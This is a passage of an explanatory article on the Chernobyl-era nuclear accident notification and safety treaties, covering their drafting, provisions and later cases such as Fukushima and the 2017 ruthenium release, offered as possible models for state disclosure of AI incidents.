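# The Early Notification Convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety as models for disclosing AI incidents

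## What gap did Chernobyl expose, and what are the two treaties?

States negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Early Notification Convention (1986) obliges a state to warn others promptly when a nuclear accident under its jurisdiction or control may spread radioactive material across a border. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) obliges a state to report regularly on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants and to take other states' questions about its reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, relays the warnings and organises the meetings where states discuss the reports. A state or regional organisation bound by one of the treaties is called a party to it.

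The treaties also interest people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A state AGI project is one that a government owns, directs or has placed under its secrecy rules. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development or use causes harm, or in which the system escapes its intended limits in a way that could cause harm. The treaties are candidate models for a state AGI project because they bind governments that run a dangerous technology themselves, as the Soviet government ran Chernobyl. The Early Notification Convention offers a model for urgent warnings, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety offers one for routine safety reports. Neither provides for inspectors, which makes them easier for a secretive government to accept.

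### From the explosion to Gorbachev's proposal

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Written reports went up the chain the same day. *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP*, a secret report by the plant's director (Bryukhanov, 1986), put the time at 1:25 a.m. *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*, a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee by the first deputy minister of power (Makukhin, 1986), put it at 1:21. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's general secretary, got a telephone call at 5 a.m. He later wrote that the caller described a serious accident and a fire but an intact reactor, and that nobody in the leadership realised until the evening that the reactor had blown up. By his account, ignorance explains the leadership's public silence on the first day, but not on the next two.

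Wind meanwhile carried the fallout to Scandinavia. Instruments in Finland, Denmark and Sweden detected abnormal radiation on 27 April, according to a news report of the time reprinted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011). The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986) reports that at around ten the next morning, Sweden's radiation protection institute heard that gate monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power plant had sounded as employees were leaving. The Swedes had no reason yet to suspect a source abroad and first feared a leak at Forsmark itself. Two members of Sweden's geological survey (SGU) recall in *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* that they took a spectrometer up to a roof in Uppsala and found clearly raised radiation that was not natural.

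Sweden's embassy in Moscow then told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. The authorities denied it, the Kyiv Post reports, and still did not confirm it when asked again that afternoon. Yet the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed the accident that same day. Its minutes, published in translation by the National Security Archive as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), begin with a report of an explosion, one death, one missing worker and a radiation level of 1,000 roentgen. They end with a resolution that included an announcement for the press.

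That evening, the official Soviet news agency, Tass, announced the accident in four sentences that gave neither its date nor any idea of its seriousness. Even so, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, by UPI's Moscow correspondent (Christensen, 1986), called the announcement unprecedented. Almost three days had passed since the explosion, and Sweden had learned of the fallout from its own instruments rather than from Moscow.

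In a televised address to the country on 14 May, Gorbachev maintained that the leadership had informed the public and the world as soon as it had reliable information, according to the archive summary in Suspilne's *Gorbachev* (1986). He accused the United States and its allies over their reaction to the disaster, and called for an international regime for safe nuclear energy that included a system for reporting accidents. Washington rejected the accusations but took up the proposal. In its reply, held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (1986), the White House strongly supported prompt reporting.

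Gorbachev (1986) gave the details in *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, addressed to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general. He put notification first among the things required and suggested that a special convention might establish the duty to notify. He wanted it to cover accidents and malfunctions at nuclear power plants that released radioactivity, but did not say the radioactivity had to cross a border. By September the Soviet Union had added that condition. The programme it put to the IAEA referred to discharges that might involve a transboundary release, meaning radioactive material that crosses, or may cross, an international frontier.

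### The rules before 1986

The Soviet Union broke no treaty by keeping quiet about Chernobyl. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, explains that states had accepted few binding commitments on nuclear safety of any kind, although aviation and shipping had long been subject to binding international rules. Three IAEA lawyers write in that volume that governments regarded the safety of nuclear power stations as their own affair because the stations stay in one place, whereas ships and aircraft move between jurisdictions.

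In the mid-1960s, the IAEA worked on a multilateral agreement about emergency assistance but gave it up as unattainable. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States revived the idea, and the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked for a group of government representatives to prepare a convention. In a 1982 questionnaire described by the US General Accounting Office (GAO, 1985), 44 of 56 countries indicated that they might be unable to handle a major radiation accident alone. But a binding text would take time to negotiate, so the IAEA's members settled for advice first.

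The IAEA published its advice on warnings in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union but not Sweden, had worked on it. The guidelines defined an event as reportable if it released, or could release, radioactive material that might cross a border and matter for safety on the other side. Chernobyl fit this definition well, but the guidelines were not binding. Neighbouring states "may wish to consider" making arrangements with each other, and until two governments had done so, neither was obliged to warn the other. The practical test was also narrower than the definition. A state should alert its neighbour when the emergency planning zone around a plant crossed their common border, and no such zone around Chernobyl would have come anywhere near Sweden.

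Some European states already had binding agreements before Chernobyl. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed one with the IAEA in 1963 on helping each other in radiation accidents, and in the years before Chernobyl many neighbouring states made bilateral agreements on early warning and the exchange of information. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) highlighted those that France, a nuclear-armed state, made with Switzerland in 1979 and with West Germany in 1981. They covered any event that might have radiological effects across the border, not only accidents in peaceful nuclear activities, but they exempted information that was secret for military reasons. Such agreements bound only the governments that signed them, and none gave Sweden a right to information from the Soviet Union.

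### One treaty in four months, the other in eight years

On 21 May 1986, a week after Gorbachev's speech, the IAEA's executive body, the Board of Governors, called for experts to draft two agreements, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. Delegates from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the drafting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, adopted them at a special session on 26 September.

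The drafters could move this quickly partly because they had the 1985 guidelines to build on. These already contained the idea of a release that crosses a border and is of "radiological safety significance", and they listed the facts a neighbouring state would need, such as the time of the accident and the weather. The Early Notification Convention kept both in much the same form, but it turned the recommendation into a duty and extended the right to be warned beyond neighbouring states.

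Reaching consensus quickly also meant deferring proposals for broader reporting. Several governments wanted the duty to extend to accidents with nuclear weapons, or to less severe accidents. The Netherlands asked IAEA members to report voluntarily every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant's perimeter. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported from Vienna that the conference passed all such proposals to the Board for later discussion. Instead of accepting an obligation, the five nuclear-armed states of the day pledged to disclose a weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

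Fifty states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, signed the treaty at once. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after the required three signatories had consented to be bound. That was six months and a day after the explosion. The treaty now has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

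Under this treaty, a party must give a notification, which is a prompt warning about one event. The duty applies only when something goes wrong and the event meets a set of conditions, called the trigger. A state whose reactors never have a serious accident may go decades without having to send a notification.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires every party to submit a national report before each review meeting, explaining how it meets its obligations under the treaty. The meetings may be no more than three years apart. Other parties then peer-review the report through written questions and discussion. These reports are meant to make accidents less likely by showing each country's arrangements to experts, whereas a notification helps people in other countries protect themselves from an accident that has happened or is under way.

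States took much longer to agree on the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). A diplomatic conference adopted it on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. Part of the delay after adoption came from the requirement that twenty-two states join, seventeen of them with a reactor that had operated. The Early Notification Convention had needed only three states. The larger difficulty was probably the subject, because a promise to warn of an accident requires nothing of a government until one happens, whereas a promise about safety affects its licensing, its budgets and its choice of which old reactors to keep open.

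In 1986, Gorbachev's letter to Blix mentioned international verification, "where appropriate", of whether states followed IAEA safety recommendations, and Blix said that September that the agency would consider mandatory minimum standards. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety includes neither. Its preamble reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant, commits the parties to general principles instead of detailed standards, and calls the treaty an "incentive Convention".

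An incentive convention relies on shared interest and peer scrutiny, without inspection or penalties. Parties are legally required to report, but a party that reports poor results faces nothing worse than awkward questions. N. Pelzer, a contributor to the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, describes the form as a mixture of binding law and soft law, meaning norms that guide without binding. He judged it the only form that states would accept for nuclear safety. In 2006 he left open whether it would do any good and called for monitoring of how it worked in practice.

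### A state reporting on itself

Both treaties place their duties on states, and at Chernobyl the state was also the operator. The director who wrote the first report ran a state plant. The deputy minister who wrote to the Central Committee belonged to the same government, as did the safety regulator, a state committee whose work Gorbachev promised Blix he would improve. The Politburo decided what to tell the press. Boris Shcherbina, a deputy premier, led the government's investigation of the accident and later led the delegation that signed the Early Notification Convention in Vienna.

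Where a private company owns the plant, the regulator can report the company's failure without admitting one by its own government, and the foreign ministry can pass the news on with little embarrassment. Under state ownership, the operator, the regulator and the body that must notify other countries all answer to the same leaders, so reporting an accident honestly means admitting those leaders' failure. The incentive to conceal can last beyond the first days. In 1992 the newspaper Izvestia published an analysis of declassified Chernobyl documents, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted its charge that the leadership had invented separate "categories of truth" for the East, the West, the IAEA and the Soviet public. This is one newspaper's interpretation of the files, published when few Russians had reason to defend the old Politburo, but it fits the denials the Swedish embassy received while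 the Politburo had the accident on its agenda.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety partly addresses the problem by requiring each party to separate its regulator effectively from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. But this separation is within one state, and both bodies may still answer to the same government.

The Early Notification Convention leaves the problem largely unsolved, because the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether it must notify others. Shcherbina explained the silence of April 1986 by saying that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave Soviet territory. A government could still give that explanation under the treaty. When reporters in Vienna asked Blix what difference the treaty would have made in April, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

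## What must a state report under the Early Notification Convention?

Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention describes the accidents that count, and Article 2 sets out the main duty, which is for the party responsible for such an accident to warn others. The other fifteen articles deal with what the warning contains, how it is sent, and disagreements between parties. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces all seventeen articles in full.

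### The trigger

Under Article 1, five conditions must all hold before a party has to notify anyone:

1. An accident has happened.
2. It involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list, and that facility or activity belongs to the party itself or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
3. Radioactive material is escaping or is likely to escape.
4. The material has crossed an international border or may cross one.
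5. It could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The treaty does not define "accident". Berthold Moser, a lawyer whose 1989 commentary appears in the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, takes the word to mean something that happens suddenly or within a very short time and causes, or will probably cause, injury or damage, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. A leak that continues for years fits this definition poorly. Sabotage is also a difficult case, because a deliberate explosion is not an accident in ordinary speech, though the neighbours need the same warning. Without any change to the treaty, the IAEA's operations manual for nuclear emergencies has taken account of deliberate acts since 2004.

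The list of facilities and activities has six entries:

- any nuclear reactor, "wherever located";
- any nuclear fuel cycle facility, meaning a plant that makes reactor fuel or processes it after use;
- any facility that manages radioactive waste;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste;
- the making, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes (radioactive materials) for farming, industry, medicine and related research;
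- the use of radioisotopes to power objects in space.

A state must notify whether it runs a plant itself or licenses a private company to run it. Moser places the duty on the state where the plant stands. For a ship or aircraft carrying nuclear fuel, he places it on the state that owns the craft or, if the owner is private, the state that registered it. For a satellite, the duty falls on the launching state.

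The conditions about the release require less certainty at each step. Radioactive material must be escaping or "likely" to escape, but it need only be true that the release "may" cross a border and "could" matter abroad. A party with a badly damaged reactor must therefore warn its neighbours once escape is probable, even if no radioactivity has got out yet. It has no duty to report if escape was possible but improbable, which excludes most near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

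The Convention also leaves out accidents that do harm only in the country where they occur. When Italy ratified the treaty in 1990, it deposited a declaration with the IAEA that called Article 1 unsatisfactory and maintained that states should give notice of every accident, including those whose effects stay inside the country. Saudi Arabia had declared much the same a few months earlier. Neither declaration changed the other parties' obligations.

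### Who decides, and why there is no number

In practice, the party that has had the accident decides whether the conditions hold. No article allows the IAEA or a neighbouring state to declare that an accident meets the conditions, and none gives anyone access to the site. Cameron (1988) read this treaty and its companion on emergency assistance as showing that the parties were determined to keep national control over nuclear matters.

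Legally, the conditions do not depend on what the party believes, so a tribunal could later find that its government had misjudged them. But the ruling would come far too late to help anyone shelter from fallout.

The trigger also sets no numerical threshold for the quantity of radioactivity at the plant, the radiation level at the border or the distance between them. The drafters probably left numbers out because they had less than four weeks to agree on a text, and a number would have started a new technical argument, while the 1985 guidelines had already supplied the phrase "radiological safety significance".

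A numerical threshold would also work poorly for early warning. The same release can endanger a town ten kilometres away and be harmless at a thousand, depending on the wind and rain, so any single figure for the plant would be too high for some neighbours and too low for others. A threshold measured at the border would trigger a warning only after the radioactivity had arrived, and neither kind of threshold would cover a release that is likely but has not yet happened.

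The drawback is that governments have discretion over whether to report an accident. Two honest governments can disagree about whether the same accident could matter abroad, and a government that would prefer to stay quiet can argue that it could not.

### What the party must tell, and to whom

Once the trigger is met, Article 2 requires the party to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected. In this first message, the party must report the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The party must then "promptly" supply any available information that would help those states limit the radiological consequences. It may send the notification and the later information directly or through the IAEA. An affected state does not have to be a party to receive the warning.

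The treaty sets no deadline in hours. In *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*, Flakus and Johnson (1998), the latter then the IAEA's legal adviser, paraphrase the duty as one to notify "immediately", which does not settle when the duty begins. A government cannot warn of an accident it has not heard about, and no article obliges it to make plant operators report to it within a set time. A plant director who hides an accident from his own ministry can therefore delay the international warning without his government breaking any clear deadline.

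Under Article 4, the IAEA must immediately inform all parties, all its member states, any other state that may be affected and the relevant international organisations. A government that complies therefore cannot limit its warning to one friendly neighbour. But the IAEA supplies the detailed information only to parties, member states and organisations that ask for it.

Article 5 lists what the detailed information must include:

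- the time, the nature of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop, so far as these bear on the release across borders;
- the general character of the release, including its quantity, composition and effective height, since material that rises higher tends to travel further;
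- the present and forecast weather and water conditions;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- the way the release will probably behave over time.

Nearly everything on this list concerns the radioactivity and where it is going. The reactor's design and purpose are not on it, and the cause matters only as far as it affects the release. This makes compliance easier for a government with secrets to keep, because it can help its neighbours protect themselves without explaining what the facility was for. The party can also give information in confidence, which restricts what the recipients may do with it. The duty covers only data "then available" to the party, so a government need not wait for complete information before reporting, but it will have little to report if it has taken few measurements.

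The party must send further information at suitable intervals until the emergency ends. Article 6 adds a duty to answer questions promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". Moser points out that only an affected party can invoke this duty, which excludes affected states outside the treaty and parties that the accident has not touched. Article 6 also applies to a party that is "providing information" under Article 2. On a literal reading, a government that denies having had an accident does not yet have a duty under Article 6 to answer its neighbours' questions, although it breaks Article 2 if the trigger is met. This limit would have mattered to Sweden in April 1986.

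The remaining practical duties take effect before any accident. Under Article 7, each party must name a contact point that is always available and the authorities that will send and receive warnings, and must keep these details current. Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities of its own but borders a state outside the treaty that does can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system. This is the only article that deals with discovering an accident in a state that has no duty to report it.

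### Military reactors and nuclear weapons

The phrase "any nuclear reactor wherever located" contains no exception for the armed forces. Moser concluded that the treaty applies to both civil and military reactors, whether stationary or mobile. On that reading, it covers reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers, and those that make plutonium for bombs. It also has no exemption for military secrets, unlike France's agreements with Switzerland and West Germany.

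India seems to have read the text more narrowly, since it declared on ratifying in 1988 that the treaty should have required notification of accidents in any facility, vessel or aircraft, whether peaceful or military. Moser's reading fits the words better. A submarine's reactor is a nuclear reactor, and "wherever located" is hard to explain if the drafters meant only fixed civil plants.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are not on the list. Under Article 3, parties "may notify" other states of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover, but the state that had the accident decides whether to do so. Moser called the omission of weapons regrettable and attributed it to nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to accept international rules for their military sector. A state with a secret AGI project would be similarly unwilling to accept a treaty on AI incidents.

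In 1986, the five officially recognised nuclear-weapon states pledged to report some accidents that the convention does not oblige them to report. According to statements that Egypt and Sri Lanka deposited with the IAEA when they joined, China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had declared themselves ready, "on a voluntary basis", to notify the IAEA and affected states of any accident outside Article 1 that might have radiological consequences across a border. Only the United Kingdom repeated the pledge in a formal declaration when it ratified, affirming that it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states of such an accident to military facilities or equipment.

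Governments have disagreed about the legal force of the pledges. India called them "solemn assurances", gave them the same validity as other international commitments, and cited them as its reason for ratifying a treaty it considered defective. Under international law, a public promise can bind a state if the state intended to be bound. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the words "voluntary" and "in practice" suggest that the states making these pledges did not intend to be bound. India described the pledges as it wanted them to be, and it would have trouble enforcing them.

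The pledges also cover only those five states. India, Pakistan and Israel are parties, but none of them made a similar promise about its own weapons when it joined.

### Three invented accidents

Suppose a fire breaks out at night in a research reactor twenty kilometres from a border, and the wind is blowing towards the border. Instruments outside the building show nothing unusual, but the fire has cut the power to the cooling pumps, and the engineers expect the fuel to start failing by morning. The Convention applies because this is an accident at a listed facility, a release is likely, and the material may cross the border and could affect safety on the other side. The government must notify its neighbour and the IAEA at once, without waiting for instruments outside the building to detect a release.

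The state would have no duty to report if the fire were in an office wing and never threatened the cooling, because no release would be likely. This would be true even if villagers across the border could see the smoke and their government wanted to be told. Article 3 would still allow the state to notify that government, and it would be sensible to do so.

If the core of a large power reactor melts 1,500 kilometres from the nearest border and the containment, the thick shell around the reactor, holds, this plainly counts as an accident at a listed facility. But the treaty requires notification only if radioactive material has been released or is likely to be. It does not specify what the material must escape from, though the natural reading is that it must get out into the environment. On that reading, if the engineers have good reason to trust the containment, no such release is likely,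 and the government may lawfully tell nobody abroad.

Suppose that pressure inside the containment is rising and the engineers give it an even chance of lasting two days. A government could argue that even odds do not make a release "likely", or that 1,500 kilometres is far enough for the fallout to thin out. Both arguments are weak, especially the second, since fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms at Forsmark, more than a thousand kilometres away. But the government would be judging its own arguments when it had a strong incentive to accept them. Under Italy's proposal to notify every accident, the melted core alone would require notification.

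If a bomber carrying a nuclear warhead crashed five kilometres from a border, the warhead's conventional explosive could go off without causing a nuclear explosion and scatter plutonium into the neighbouring country. Even if the plutonium affected safety there, the Convention would not require the bomber's state to report the accident, because a warhead is not a reactor, a fuel plant or a waste facility, and its plutonium is not meant for farming, industry or medicine. The neighbour could appeal to a voluntary pledge if the bomber belonged to one of the five states that made declarations in 1986, but not if it belonged to India, Pakistan or Israel.

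A fire in a missile submarine's reactor compartment can trigger the duty to notify, at least on Moser's reading, but a fire that breaks open one of the same submarine's warheads cannot.

### The incident centre, USIE and INES

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre receives warnings around the clock. It took its present form in 2005, replacing an older emergency response centre. Three IAEA lawyers, writing in the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, explain that several events over the years had fallen outside the treaty's strict scope, and that the centre now handles any event that may have radiological consequences, whatever the cause. It accepts advisory messages as well as formal notifications, so a government can report an accident without first settling whether it meets the treaty's trigger.

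National authorities can send their reports through an IAEA web portal, the Unified System for Information Exchange (USIE), or through other channels described in the agency's operations manual. The agency published its first such manual in 1989 to turn the treaty's articles into working procedures.

The IAEA also runs emergency exercises. In May 2005, states and organisations spent two days exchanging information about a simulated emergency at Romania's Cernavoda plant. The national authorities have met regularly in Vienna since 2001, and their twelfth meeting drew 268 participants from 113 countries, according to the IAEA. These exercises and meetings do not add to any state's legal duties, but they probably make a prompt warning more likely, because the officials who must send it know the procedure and the people who will receive it.

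Press reports of nuclear accidents usually mention a different instrument, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and Chernobyl is rated 7, the highest level.

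A state's duty to notify does not depend on an accident's INES rating. The treaty predates the scale and uses a different test. INES ratings take account of damage inside the plant, whereas the duty to notify depends on effects abroad. Three Mile Island is rated 5, mainly because its core was badly damaged, although little radioactivity left the site. The contained meltdown in the second invented case would probably be rated about as high without creating any duty to notify, while even a small release near a border could create one.

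A notification is due as soon as the conditions hold, so a government must not wait for the rating before it warns its neighbours. The rating depends on an assessment that experts may revise for weeks.

### Membership, disputes and withdrawal

The IAEA's official status list showed 133 parties in November 2023. Three states have joined since, bringing the total to 136. Liberia joined in September 2024, according to *Convention du 26 septembre 1986 sur la notification rapide d’un accident nucléaire* (2025) in Fedlex, the Swiss government's legal gazette. Uzbekistan joined in April 2025 and Kyrgyzstan in September 2025. The four organisations among the parties are the European Atomic Energy Community, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization.

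The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists thirty-one of the 132 states as having at least one operating nuclear power plant. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only North Korea is not a party. It signed the treaty in 1986 and declared that it would apply it provisionally, given the urgency of nuclear safety, but has never ratified it.

If two parties disagree about whether one of them should have given a warning, Article 11 requires them to consult first. If they haven't settled the dispute after a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. If they choose arbitration and cannot agree within six months on how to organise it, either may ask the president of the court or the UN secretary-general to appoint arbitrators. A government could face a binding ruling that it had wrongly kept silent, but only a year or more after the other party first complained.

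Any state can avoid even this by declaring, when it joins, that it does not accept arbitration, the court or both. Thirty-six parties have rejected both, according to the declarations deposited with the IAEA, and Iraq has rejected part of the arbitration procedure. The thirty-six include the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan and Israel. The United Kingdom is the only nuclear-armed party that accepts the full procedure. States still make such declarations, as Uzbekistan did in May 2025.

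A declaration rejecting compulsory dispute settlement under Article 11 applies both to cases the state might bring and to cases against it. Sweden has made no such declaration, but it still could not use Article 11 to bring Russia before a court, because Russia insists that every party to a dispute must consent each time. Negotiation is the only remedy the treaty guarantees in disputes with most of the states whose accidents could do the greatest harm.

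Widening the range of accidents that states must report would also require their consent. Two-thirds of all parties must adopt an amendment, and it then binds only those that separately agree to it. Even if a majority extended the convention to weapon accidents, the change would not bind any nuclear-armed state that had not accepted it.

No party has withdrawn from the convention, though any party can do so by writing to the IAEA's director general, without giving reasons. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the letter arrives, so a government cannot escape the duty to report an accident by withdrawing when it happens.

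## Have states reported when the Early Notification Convention applied?

Governments have told the IAEA about many nuclear accidents and scares since 1986, but it is hard to find one that a government reported because Article 2 of the Early Notification Convention required it to. The IAEA does not appear to publish a count of such notifications. Japan probably did not report even the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the worst since Chernobyl, under Article 2. The IAEA (2011) noted in *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident*, a report to its Board of Governors, that Japan had provided its information under Article 3, which covers voluntary reports.

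The IAEA runs its emergency arrangements the same way whether or not a government invokes the treaty, so the treaty's own effect is hard to see. A government that reports to the agency may be meeting a legal duty or acting voluntarily. According to the IAEA, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told a 2022 meeting on the two emergency conventions that everything the agency had done to inform the world about Ukraine's nuclear sites during the war had gone through this framework.

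### Fukushima: three hours to name the plant

The earthquake struck off Japan's main island at 14:46 local time on 11 March 2011, and the tsunami reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant about fifty minutes later. The table combines the IAEA's log, converted to Japanese time, with the times when TEPCO, the plant's private operator, alerted the Japanese government.

| Time in Japan | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake strikes |
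| 15:42 | Daiichi loses all AC power; an IAEA earthquake specialist alerts the agency's emergency manager |
| 16:21 | The IAEA makes contact with Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA |
| 16:45 | Emergency cooling fails at Daiichi, and TEPCO notifies the government |
| 17:45 | NISA's first emergency message reaches the IAEA and mentions only another plant, Onagawa |
| 18:39 | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Daiichi |
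| 18:45 | NISA's second message names Daiichi |
| 19:03 | Japan declares a nuclear emergency |

Japan named the plant in an emergency message about three hours after it lost power and two hours after TEPCO reported the cooling failure. The IAEA had contacted Japan first, after learning of the earthquake from its own seismic safety centre. The log is not fully consistent, since it also records the agency passing on NISA's "message no. 1" thirty-nine minutes before the first message arrived. Even so, the delay was only hours, whereas almost three days passed between the Chernobyl explosion and the announcement by Tass.

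Whether Japan had a duty to send these messages depends on the last part of the trigger, which is met if a release "could" matter for safety in another country. Article 2 probably applied, because a reactor without cooling is likely to release radioactivity, and some of it may cross a border. As an island country, Japan could have argued that a release was unlikely to matter for safety in countries hundreds of kilometres away, but on the evening of 11 March nobody knew how much would escape from three reactors. The IAEA's reference to Article 3 made little practical difference, because Japan kept sending information and had sent more than 950 messages by early June.

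The messages were frequent but not always accurate. Late on 11 March, Vienna time, the IAEA reported, citing Japanese officials, that water still covered the fuel in all three reactors that had been running. TEPCO's later analysis found that damage to the fuel in unit 1 had begun many hours earlier, at about 19:30 Japanese time. The operators were relying on gauges that no longer worked properly. Japan had no better readings to give, and the treaty only requires a party to send the information it has.

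The IAEA reported the explosion at unit 3 faster than the one at unit 1. Unit 1's building exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, and the agency sent updated information to national contact points about three hours later. When unit 3 exploded on 14 March, the agency sent them confirmation within 45 minutes.

The public waited longer for information. TerraDaily's *UN atomic watchdog under fire over role in Japan crisis* reported that a statement on the first explosion took about six hours to appear on the IAEA's website. The site kept crashing under the traffic, so officials posted notices on Facebook instead. Yukiya Amano, then director general, did not appear before the press until three days after the earthquake.

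According to the IAEA, Amano described the agency's job as exchanging "verified, official information" between Japan and other member states. This was a fair account of its legal position, but it meant that the Japanese government controlled how quickly and how well the agency was informed. He flew to Tokyo on 17 March to press for faster official information, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised the highest level of transparency. The agency posted liaison officers to Tokyo to improve communication with NISA and sent teams to take their own radiation measurements. Japan had asked for experts on 15 March but did not invoke the separate convention on emergency assistance, which covers such requests.

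Amano began calling for changes to the emergency framework while he was still touring Japan, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. In September 2011, the IAEA's members adopted a twelve-part action plan on nuclear safety. Its measures included asking the agency to analyse the available information in an emergency and forecast how events might develop, instead of only relaying the affected state's reports. The USIE portal replaced the restricted website where the agency had posted Japan's messages. Governments did not amend the treaty, so the trigger is still the one the drafters wrote in the summer of 1986.

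### Krško and Taishan: reports below the trigger

In 2008, Slovenia reported an event it could probably have kept to itself. On 4 June, coolant began leaking inside the containment of the Krško nuclear power plant, and the operators shut the reactor down. No radioactivity escaped, but Slovenia's regulator sent an alert the same day through the European Union's own system for urgent radiological information, and the European Commission announced it to the public.

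The alert made headlines across Europe for an event that Slovenia later rated at zero on the INES scale. The regulator had also mistakenly marked its message to Austria as an exercise, and the Austrian government complained. The Early Notification Convention did not require a warning, because no release was likely. Slovenia was embarrassed for a few days, but this was a small harm compared with the benefit of a warning that might have mattered if the leak had grown. Slovenia was also acting within the European Union, whose members expect to be told of such events, so the case is weak evidence for what the Convention achieves by itself.

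China was less forthcoming about the Taishan plant in Guangdong province in 2021. Some fuel rods in its first reactor had developed leaks, and radioactive gases had built up in the cooling water. This became public on 14 June, when CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that had helped build the plant, had warned the US government of an "imminent radiological threat" while seeking permission to provide technical help. EDF, Framatome's parent company and a part-owner of the plant, said it had first learned of the gases in October 2020.

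The Chinese authorities then said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had failed, that radioactivity in the coolant was within the permitted limits, and that no radioactivity had leaked into the environment. They gave the IAEA a similar account after the agency contacted them. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July to examine the fuel.

On these facts, China did not breach the treaty. Leaking fuel rods are a familiar fault, and the gases were inside a system designed to hold them. But the news report came eight months after EDF was first informed. During that time, foreign governments depended on a Chinese state company's judgement that the fault would not get worse, and the treaty gave them no right to ask about it.

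### The ruthenium cloud over Europe

In the autumn of 2017, most European countries detected airborne ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel and does not occur in nature. France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, heard on 3 October that Italy had detected it and began checking its own stations' filters, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The highest reading reported to the IAEA was 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre, in Bucharest on 30 September, about three thousand times the peak in Nice. Even that level was far too low to require protective measures.

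IRSN ruled out a reactor accident, which would have spread many other radioactive substances as well, and a falling satellite, because the IAEA established that none carrying ruthenium had fallen to earth. It then used weather data and 368 measurements from 28 countries to test where a release could have produced the observed pattern. IRSN estimated that 100 to 300 terabecquerels were released between the Volga and the Urals in the last week of September. Germany's radiation protection office also found the southern Urals the most probable region but could not rule out other parts of southern Russia.

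Some stations had also picked up traces of ruthenium-103. Chemistry World reported that IRSN had concluded the material probably escaped while a plant was processing fuel or refining fission products, and thought refining more likely. Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, belongs to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. IRSN pointed out that Mayak had been due to make a source of cerium-144 that year.

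The IAEA formally asked its members for information. Thirty-six countries sent measurements. All of them, and nine others that had no monitoring equipment, denied that anything on their territory could explain the ruthenium. The agency said it could not locate the release "without factual reporting" from the state where it happened.

The IAEA's table, circulated to governments on 13 October, included only two Russian readings, which showed no ruthenium in Yekaterinburg and a minimal level in St Petersburg. But Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, had much higher figures from two posts near Mayak. At Argayash, the ruthenium level on 25 September was 986 times the previous month's background. The service's director later said that it had put these data on its websites the same day the table went out. The Russian state had therefore published the most telling measurements at home, but they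 were not at first in the IAEA's table.

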